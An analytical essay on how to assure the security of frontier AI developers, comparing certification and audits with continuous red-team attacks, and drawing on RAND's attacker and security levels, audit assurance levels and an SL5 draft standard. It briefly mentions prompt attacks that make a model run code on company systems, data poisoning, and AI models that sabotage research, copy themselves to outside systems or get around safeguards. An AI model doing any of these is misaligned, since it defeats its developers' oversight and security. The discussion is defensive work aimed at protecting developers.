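# Certification versus continuous red-team testing for the security of frontier AI developers

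## What has to be assured, and the two ways of doing it

Security assurance is evidence that justifies an outsider's confidence in an organisation's defences. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable models. Governments, customers, insurers, investors and the general public worry that criminals or foreign states will steal what these companies have built, or secretly damage it. There are two main ways to supply the evidence. An assessor can review the company against written requirements and issue a certificate or an opinion, or testers can repeatedly attack the company with its permission and report how far they got. A certificate is easy to read and compare, but it goes out of date, and a company can earn one by filling in forms. It is harder to pass an attack with paperwork, but the results cover only the routes that the attackers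 tried.

### What a developer has to protect

Most discussion starts with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, concentrated on them in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they combine the products of expensive computing power, data and research in one thing that a thief can copy. Its report put training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can run the model without paying those costs, though he needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training.

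Research insights are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights run to terabytes and can sit on a few guarded servers, whereas an insight may fit into a couple of sentences that a researcher can remember. The experts consulted for the paper ranked human spying as the most serious threat, and also worried a good deal about indiscretion at conferences and parties. This makes insights difficult for any assurance scheme to cover. A tester clearly succeeds by copying a dummy file from the weight server, but it is much less obvious what test would establish that no researcher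 has described a training trick to the wrong person.

The systems used for training also need assurance, because an attacker may prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Thiergart argued that this incentive grows as rival developers become more evenly matched, since one that loses weeks or months at a critical moment might never catch up. She was describing sabotage subtle enough that the victim sees only disappointing results. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI systems, recommends that testers try to break into training data repositories, computing clusters and development pipelines.

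Outsiders can see very little of how well a company protects any of this. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly publish, but secrecy also hides weak defences. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that when developers show non-public material to third parties, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

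The record of incidents does not settle the matter either. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, though a leak is not the same as a theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed public cases could therefore reflect either good defences or thefts that stayed secret.

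### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A claim that a developer is secure needs to specify which attackers it is secure against. Most later work uses the terms from RAND's report, which defines five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) for attackers and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. The OC levels describe a single operation rather than a whole organisation, so a state agency may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another.

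| Level | Example of an attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Example of a defence added at the matching SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but far more access) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
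| 4 | A leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge | Weights on a completely isolated network |

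RAND words its claims more cautiously at the highest security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber powers, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart their top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and Thiergart co-leads a task force that is trying to make it achievable.

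To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and phishing to bribery, stray electromagnetic signals and armed break-in. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for those above them, so a company could defend itself well against every criminal group without ever considering those eight. Strong defenses in one category also don't make up for a gap in another. For example, if there is a second, less protected copy of the weights on the network, an attacker can go after that copy instead, however well the main one is protected.

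The 2024 report already listed "advanced third-party red-teaming that reasonably simulates relevant threat actors" among its urgent measures for developers, and RAND thought most of those measures feasible within about a year. One co-author, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which sells red-teaming to AI developers. That is a reason to treat the advice with care more than to dismiss it, since it also drew on interviews with some thirty experts. The testing gets harder with each security level. SL2 calls for external reviews and a bug bounty. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, funds it properly and shows it the design and code. SL4 adds testers with experience of intelligence agencies and actual attempts to extract the model weights. At SL5, the company searches for zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to those who could fix them.

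RAND's levels also include many ordinary compliance requirements. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, and SL4 includes the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. The report therefore supports using both red teams and checklists, rather than one in place of the other.

RAND says that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less on the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against anybody, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor who certified a company at SL4 today would therefore be using a list of measures that specialists dispute. It is also unclear which levels developers have reached. Thiergart estimated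 in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower, and she said that nobody states this publicly.

### Certificates, audits and kinds of attack

People use the names for these activities loosely, and a company can gain a lot from the looseness, so it is worth fixing them.

A certificate is a formal statement by an accredited body that a product or organisation met a written standard when the body reviewed it. An audit is an independent examination of records, systems and staff that ends in an opinion and may lead to a certificate. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" broadly to mean that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Security is one of four risk areas they want auditors to cover.

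In a penetration test, testers look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems, usually within a fixed time. A red team is a group of people, or AI agents they direct, whom the organisation authorises to attack its networks, buildings and staff as a real adversary would. The team pursues a goal, such as reaching the model weights, rather than testing a list of systems. A threat-led penetration test falls between the two, with testers attacking live systems in scenarios based on intelligence about real adversaries. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. In a government exercise, the state supplies or commissions the attackers. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US government fund periodic exercises of this kind at frontier companies, with intelligence-community teams trying to break into the infrastructure. Government teams have the advantage of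 classified knowledge about how foreign services operate, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes developers lack.

In AI, "red-teaming" more often means testing a model than testing its developer's security. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the common usage, in which experts act as adversaries and stress-test a model to uncover weaknesses and draw out risky capabilities. They might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon. Outsiders learn from this how the model behaves when someone misuses it, but almost nothing about whether someone could steal its weights. A developer can therefore truthfully report months of red-teaming without anyone having attacked its network.

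The two activities overlap at one point. RAND's attack vectors include prompts that cause a model to run code on the company's machines, so an attacker who tricks the model could use it to break into the company's systems. Testing for this takes both sets of skills. According to *AI Integrity*, they rarely come together because ordinary red teams tend to know little about attacks on machine learning, and machine learning specialists may have no experience of working like a state's hackers.

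### Two differences that the debate runs together

Certification and continuous red-teaming differ in both timing and method. Certification involves checking security against a list at intervals, while continuous red-teaming involves attacking all the time. Timing and method can be chosen separately, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Checking a list | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| At intervals | Certificate or audit opinion | Periodic attack test |
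| All the time | Continuous monitoring | Standing red team or bug bounty |

Continuous monitoring here means frequent or automated checks that the required controls are in place, with no attack involved. People often leave it out of the debate, even though it addresses one of the two standard complaints about certificates. It does not address the other.

Suppose an assessor confirms in March that every server holding sensitive data requires a second login factor, and in April an engineer sets up a new server without it. The certificate is now wrong, but an automated check would catch the error within the hour, with no need for an attack test. Now suppose every server complies, and an intruder calls the help desk, pretends to be a researcher who has lost her phone, and persuades the staff to reset her login. The monitoring would show no fault, but even a yearly attack test would have a fair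 chance of exposing the weakness.

So the objection that certificates go stale supports checking more often, and only the objection that the listed controls don't stop real intruders supports testing by attack. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", so every finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. They propose deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, along with new reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

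The columns also differ in the evidence they yield. A successful attack is close to proof of a weakness. A failed one is much harder to interpret, since it depends on who tried, for how long, and what the rules forbade. This is a serious problem for bug bounties, where a month without reports may mean that there are no flaws or that no one good was looking. A review against a list rarely proves that a defence would hold, but it can cover attacks that no sensible company would let testers act out, such as extortion of its staff or an armed break-in. An intruder needs only one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and a review can cover all of them.

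Specialists seem to want both certification and red-teaming. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects in AI security. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The red-teaming item combines the two approaches, since a specification for attacks is a written standard for how hard testers must try.

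### Three questions for any scheme

Both certification and attack testing are open to paperwork capture, in which an assurance scheme comes to produce documents that satisfy the assessor while the real defences stay unchanged. Brundage and colleagues fear that frontier audits could end up as a "checkbox exercise", and RAND describes how a prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its own security needs and towards the predefined list. Attack tests can decay in the same way if a company excludes the weight servers from the test, chooses a lenient team, or files the findings and fixes nothing. How easily this happens depends in large part on who pays the testers, who sets the scope, and what happens to a company that fails.

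RAND's figures give reason for caution in applying red-team results to state-level attackers (OC4 and OC5). A red team of ten people with three months and a million dollars would be lavish by most standards, but it has only about the resources of an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation has ten times the people and money, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the people and a thousand times the money, not counting the infrastructure a state has built up over decades. Testers can make up part of the gap if the company gives them access that a state would have to earn, such as an employee's login, but how much this helps is one of the harder questions in the subject. Certification has a different problem at these levels, because experts disagree on what the list of requirements should contain.

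A hybrid scheme makes a certificate or licence depend on the results of attack tests as well as on a review. The review provides breadth, and the tests check whether the controls work together. But combining them also changes incentives. A security chief has good reason to want a harsh red-team report when no certificate or licence depends on it. Once one does, the company has a reason to narrow the test, and testers who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient.

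## Proposals to audit or certify frontier developers

Certifying a frontier developer requires deciding how thoroughly to audit it and what security measures it must have in place. Two detailed proposals from 2026 each address one of these questions. Brundage and colleagues defined levels of audit thoroughness but left the security requirements mostly to others. A task force wrote detailed requirements for SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, but its first draft has the company's own security chief approve the buildings. Governments have so far asked for less than either proposal does.

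### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which express how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a company. Auditors reach a higher level by getting more access, spending longer on the audit and relying less on the company's own claims. The costs below are very uncertain. The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that heavy investment begins soon.

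| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see and do | What could still escape them | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Query one AI system, read some internal documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already piloted |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | See part of the models' internals, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read decision records, interview staff across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
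| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system, process or decision, with extensive automated monitoring | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Send in several independent teams, inspect sites at short notice, check tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself | Evasion techniques that the designers had never thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

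RAND's SLs describe how strong a company's defences are, whereas AALs describe how sure the auditor is about them, so a claim about security needs both. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with near certainty that a company's security is terrible, while an AAL-1 auditor who has mostly read what a company's staff gave her might report that it seems to meet SL4.

The two scales also consider different adversaries. RAND's ranks the people who attack the company, while the AALs range from an honest company that makes mistakes to one that is trying hard to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. They designed AAL-4 for cases with as little trust as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. The AALs don't specify which thieves a company should be able to keep out, so the standard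 the auditors apply has to specify that.

The lower levels provide rather thin evidence about the security of model weights. At AAL-1, auditors concentrate on one AI system and rely on written statements for much of the rest. At AAL-2, they can find basic failures of security controls in the areas they examine. They directly verify every material part of the company's security protocols only at AAL-3. Yet Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. This seems a reasonable start given what is feasible, but someone who mainly wants to know whether the weights are safe would have to wait for AAL-3.

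One of the first AAL-1 audits, in their view, was METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from two Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had more access than most outsiders get. It read an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. But the review mostly concerned the models, and it would not show how hard Anthropic's network is to break into.

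Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. One of their examples is a company whose public interface is well engineered, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but whose training servers and weight storage are comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the interface could truthfully report good security, yet a thief could steal the weights from storage and run the model without the interface's protections.

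The demands on auditors also rise with the level. A single small team can do an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires accredited organisations, which may hire specialists in areas such as security, and cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and perhaps security clearances. Philanthropists and developers now fund most of this work. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator as possible replacements, but do not choose among them.

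### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

A few million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is probably not the main obstacle to the higher levels. A harder problem is how auditors can be sure they have seen everything that matters. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out secret training runs, auditors would have to account for how the company used its computing power, and techniques for proving what a given set of chips was doing are immature. Brundage and colleagues would supplement these techniques with rewards for whistleblowers, which need no new technology.

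The auditors would also handle the secrets that the company is trying to protect. Anyone with full access to the weights, defences and incident records is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem, and Brundage and colleagues draw on their experience. One approach is to vet the auditors and divide the sensitive material among them. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its systems without revealing anything else. These proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. It runs tests inside a sealed area of a chip so that neither side sees the other's secrets.

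Auditors also have to keep their knowledge up to date. Supervisors of the largest financial institutions and of US nuclear plants do this partly by stationing staff on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest similarly embedding auditors at AI developers, with at least roughly the access of an ordinary employee. A more technical option is a data diode, a one-way link that sends out a small, pre-agreed amount of information about what a data centre is doing and cannot carry commands back in.

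### Findings that lapse

Most audits will be snapshots until such methods mature, which makes Brundage and colleagues' rule that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold important. Each certificate would define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer keeps its weights at two sites and has vetted everyone with access to them. The developer then copies the weights to a third site, run by a contractor. The finding would lapse even if the new site were secure, because nobody had checked it.

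Similarly, in aviation, an approved organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval. But AI developers change their systems far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. If small changes are enough, certificates will lapse so often that customers may stop paying attention to them. If only large changes count, a single new server with a weak password could go unreviewed.

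The rule also gives companies a reason not to warn their auditors about upcoming changes, even though the proposal asks them to, because a company that keeps quiet may keep its certificate. Automated monitoring would make such changes harder to hide, but auditors would use it extensively only at AAL-3 and above.

### The SL5 standard

None of this settles what a secure company should have in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for the most demanding case, defending against an operation in RAND's OC5 category. It is a version 0.1 draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads. About 100 people from AI developers, data centre companies and government contribute to the task force's technical work. The draft is meant to help developers be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months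 of deciding to do so. It therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It reprints each relevant control and adds the SL5 requirements. Assessors already know the catalogue, so the draft could plausibly be the basis for a certificate once it is more complete.

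Under its rules, the most sensitive systems sit in "weight enclaves", which are isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Two authorised people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. The company can enforce two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it.

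Another control caps how fast data can leave an enclave, using hardware that an intruder cannot override with software. At a cap of one megabit per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about six months, even if the attacker controlled every machine inside and nobody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a cap, since the right one depends on the size of the model and on how long the company thinks it must hold out. The method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

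Another control requires traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw or hidden back door in one does not expose the traffic.

An assessor could verify the encryption devices by inspecting them and test the cap by trying to send data faster. Other requirements are much harder to certify meaningfully. Developers must screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or trick a model, but Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". An assessor could correctly certify that a company screens its data while a capable state still gets poisoned data through. Current chips are also a problem. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design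 against physical attacks. A developer using such chips as sold would struggle to meet every requirement in the draft today.

Thiergart and colleagues still have to add most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would require and map them to the US military's rules for cloud services. In later versions, they also expect to deal more directly with AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. If none can, companies may have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

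The draft also gives the company considerable discretion. Its building rules follow those for US facilities that hold secret intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. The control on data theft requires exfiltration tests, which are attempts to smuggle data out, but the company decides how often to run them. One easy test every three years would arguably satisfy the wording. The draft credits security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, as contributors. They know the systems better than almost anyone, but they are helping to write requirements that their own employers may have to meet.

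SL5 is in some tension with the higher AALs, so the companies that most need a thorough audit may be the hardest to audit. The SL5 draft requires a continuous escort in secure areas for anyone outside the most heavily vetted group, and it bans external network connections. AAL-4 requires short-notice inspections and constant monitoring. An employee of the company being inspected would therefore have to escort an independent inspector, and even a data diode might violate the ban. Someone would have to negotiate exceptions or vet the auditors to the same standard as the staff.

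### What governments have asked for

Existing law requires much less than either proposal. Brundage and colleagues rate information security as fully included in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that rating refers to the topics covered and indicates little about how strict the requirements are. They note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Companies generally need some kind of safety and security policy, which in some places may not have to be detailed. An auditor working under such rules could check that a policy exists and that staff follow it, but would have little ground for failing a company whose policy promised very little.

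The EU code goes further by requiring outside evaluation. Developers choose whether to sign it, and those that sign and comply are presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, which continue after a model reaches the market, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. That condition could matter a lot. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised evaluation bodies employ only a few hundred people who work full time on frontier AI, so a company might truthfully say that it could not find anyone.

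Federal efforts in the United States have centred on testing models before release. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for this testing (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*). Officials can examine a new model for as long as thirty days before its developer releases it. The government calls the scheme voluntary, but De Mooy points out that it ran informally at first, without published criteria, and that in the same period an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A developer might reasonably conclude from this that refusing to take part was risky.

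The framework is confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say whether a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. These reviews may be useful to the government, but since they test models, they offer outsiders little assurance about a developer's security.

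Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body along similar lines, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and review could later become compulsory. The evaluations would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards. They would be updated quarterly, much faster than most standards bodies work, but the tests again concern models.

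A bill in Congress could come closer to auditing the companies themselves. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan produced a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026, the same week as the executive order and a rival blueprint from OpenAI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). De Mooy says the bill provides for transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. How much it would protect model weights depends on whether "security testing" ends up including attacks on the developer's own network.

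### The case for certification

Certification would let outsiders judge all developers by the same standard, whereas developers currently write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the security of model weights among their shared elements, but what each company promises may differ. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about their protections are often too vague to verify. If auditors hold each company to its own policy, the company with the least ambitious policy gets the easiest audit. A shared standard would remove that advantage. It would also help careful developers, who now pay for good security while careless rivals can make similar claims and spend less.

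A written standard is also easier to put into law, because companies need to know in advance what the state expects of them, and a red-team report comes only after the test. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls, for which the US government has long published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The same approach might suit developers' security, with a regulator publishing the controls it requires but not how its testers will try to get past them.

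Even without a new statute, a government could refuse to buy from uncertified developers, and insurers could charge them more. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement but recognise the limits. Some developers don't sell to governments, and a few, such as Safe Superintelligence, are not yet prioritising sales at all, so neither measure would affect them much.

Certification would probably help most with routine controls, which are easy to neglect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about the security of developers' internal models, lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An unauthorised group reportedly reached its Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about the same model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code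 of Claude Code. None of these lapses, as described, required anything like an OC5 attacker. A thorough checklist covers contractors' access and the settings of public-facing systems, whereas a red team told to reach the model weights might ignore a website.

An audit might not have prevented these lapses, since somebody could have misconfigured the content system soon after the auditors left. But auditors routinely ask about contractor access.

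A columnist in Semafor's *View* doubted that anyone could certify an AI model as "safe", because evaluators learn from past mistakes and AI is too new for there to have been enough of them. This objection is fair for models but weaker for a company's security, because people have decades of experience with logins, locks, contractors and spies.

### The checkbox problem

The more serious worry, which Brundage and colleagues share, is that developers may focus on satisfying the paperwork rather than on security. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to work towards it and forget what it was supposed to measure. They also expect standards to fall behind, since standards bodies take years to revise them while AI changes within months.

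Compliance on paper could become easy, as a document that METR released in November 2025 illustrates. It is an example of a company safety and security framework, based mainly on the EU code, with sample wording and placeholders for a company to complete (METR, 2025). METR warned that the example might not fully comply with the code, and said it did not believe that the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A small developer could use such a template in good faith as a starting point. But if METR is right, a company might adopt something close to it, satisfy much of what an assessor looks for on paper, and remain unsafe.

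Brundage and colleagues' main remedy is to give auditors more freedom. Auditors could choose their own methods, widen the scope when something looks wrong, and keep their tests secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse conclusion. These measures make box-ticking harder, but they also make audits less comparable, which weakens the case for a common standard, and they give companies a reason to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this trade-off between rigid and flexible standards.

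The proposed safeguard against paperwork capture is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, have a different auditor repeat some of them and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Creating this body would require legislation, which could take years. In the meantime, the proposal would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. The risk of paperwork capture is likely to be greatest in the early years of certification, when companies and auditors are forming their habits and nobody has the power to punish a bad audit.

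The worry also applies more to some controls than to others. It is much harder to fake a second encryption device, or a hardware cap that the assessor tests herself, than to produce minutes showing that an insider-threat committee met every month. A certifier could reduce the problem by preferring controls with physical or measurable results, and by refusing to let companies accredit themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, and that warning would apply to the SL5 draft's arrangement for buildings.

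Even measurable controls can fail to protect a model's weights if they are in the wrong place. An assessor who tests the cap on an enclave's outgoing data may not find a stray copy of the weights outside it, whereas an intruder looking for the easiest route might. Brundage and colleagues draw on the experience of penetration testers, who look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together, and conclude that adversarial testing should be a core part of any security audit. At AAL-4, they would even have red teams attack the auditors' own monitoring tools.

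## Proposals to attack frontier developers on purpose

The audit proposals include attack tests as one part of a wider review, but two papers from mid-2026 start with the attack tests. Gekker and colleagues want governments to red-team frontier developers, perhaps almost continuously, and want the field to write specifications for the most demanding tests. *AI Integrity* proposes a US programme in which intelligence agencies supply some of the attackers.

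### The July 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior people in AI and security, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored possible projects. Seven other experts judged how hard each project would be. Individual specialists then wrote up the projects, drawing largely on their own knowledge. The ranking is evidence that experts want specifications for red teams, but the details are the views of a few specialists.

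Irregular's commercial interest in red-teaming matters here because its researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded the company and own shares in it. According to the paper, the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market include red-team specifications. RAND's independent reviewers read this disclosure before considering whether the method could have favoured Irregular and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This seems a reasonable way to handle the conflict, but reviewers can't know whether a workshop designed by somebody else would have ranked red-teaming as highly.

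Gekker and colleagues think government teams, which have intelligence about real adversaries, can produce better assessments than commercial teams. They want agreed rules for what the teams may attack, who sees the findings, and how to make sure the company fixes the flaws.

They also suggest that continuous or near-continuous attack may prove more valuable than periodic tests. Their model is the US nuclear regulator's on-site inspectors, though those inspectors watch and check rather than attack. There is still a good argument for attacking AI developers frequently, because their systems change so often that the results of a yearly test may describe a network that no longer exists. But security staff who see test attacks every week might mistake a real intrusion for another exercise, so someone who knows the testers' plans would have to be available to identify which attacks are tests.

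A milder proposal is purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together and share what they find as they go. Gekker and colleagues expect it to yield richer findings than separate teams would, since defenders can adapt immediately. However, it gives outsiders weaker evidence, because defenders who know what is coming can't show that they would have noticed the attack on their own.

### The gap at OC5

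According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally buy red-teaming that imitates OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation.

Even twenty excellent testers working for six months would put in only ten person-years, compared with 3,000 for RAND's OC5 operation if it lasts three years. A bigger budget would help, but the state also has techniques that the testers have never seen. A developer that survives the commercial test could easily conclude that it is safe from everyone, a false sense of security that Gekker and colleagues warn about.

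Their answer is to give the red team a leg-up, meaning access or information in place of what a stronger or more patient attacker would obtain alone. They list four kinds:

- An insider's credentials, which a state might get by recruiting an employee.
- Access to part of the network, as if the team had used a zero-day to break in.
- Entry to the company's buildings.
- Full knowledge of how the systems work, guided by realistic intelligence about what adversaries can do.

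Suppose an attacker must pass four barriers to reach the weights: the office network, the research network, the machines that manage the weight store, and the store itself. The company starts its testers inside the research network, so they have two barriers left. If they reach the weights, the company has a serious problem even though the testers had help, because a state could plausibly get the same help. If they fail at the third barrier, the company has learned that these testers couldn't pass it with the tools and time they had, but a state with a second zero-day still might.

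The company could also simulate the second zero-day by giving the testers access to the management machines. But the test doesn't cover any barrier the company lets the testers skip, so a team that starts inside the weight store tests almost nothing.

Leg-ups leave several other things untested. A team that receives a researcher's login learns nothing about how hard it would be to bribe the researcher, or whether she would report the approach. A team that starts inside the network doesn't trigger the alarms that a break-in might. A six-month test can't show whether the company would notice an intruder who stays quiet for two years. The company can hand out leg-ups only for routes it has thought of, which may not include tampering with a chip before delivery.

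Tests that start by giving the red team a researcher's login are also less useful for protecting research insights, which Gekker and colleagues want red teams to target along with weights and training runs. If the insight is a few sentences in a document that any researcher can open, getting a login is most of what a thief has to do, and these tests skip that step.

Even so, leg-ups are probably the best way to learn anything about OC5 attackers from a test. A developer facing such a state should assume that the state will get in somewhere, and needs to learn how far it could go from there. The report on the test just has to be worded carefully. The evidence can support the claim that "starting with a researcher's login, the team did not reach the weights in six months", but not the claim that "the company withstood an OC5 attack".

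### Specifications for elite red teams

Gekker and colleagues say that organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may do, or have no way to enforce repairs. A company with all three problems can still truthfully say it hired a red team. Gekker and colleagues want specifications detailed enough to prevent this, with requirements that rise from OC3 to OC5. The table shows how that might work and what could still go wrong.

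| How a company can weaken a test | What a specification could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It hires too few people for too short a time | A stated budget and number of person-years of elite expertise | The company fills the hours with mediocre testers |
| It forbids the tactics most likely to work | Permission to use malware, deceive staff, enter buildings, and use real or simulated spies | Some tactics remain off limits, such as threatening a researcher's family |
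| It warns its security staff in advance | Rules on when the team may work without their knowledge | Staff guess that a test is under way |
| It files the report and repairs nothing | Deadlines for repairs, followed by a retest | Nobody outside the company has the power to enforce the deadlines |

The paper's example deadlines for repairs are two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones. Testers would then check that each repair works. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the deadlines would depend on the company's own policies or on regulation.

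Short deadlines could also encourage shallow repairs. If testers used one researcher's login to reach the machines that manage the weight store, the company could remove that researcher's access within a day and pass a narrow retest, even if forty colleagues still had the same access. Fixing the underlying design might take months. For this reason, Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define when a finding requires a change of architecture rather than a patch. They also want rules for weaknesses that the testers noticed but couldn't exploit. These are easy to ignore, but a state might manage to exploit them because it can spend years trying, longer than the testers had.

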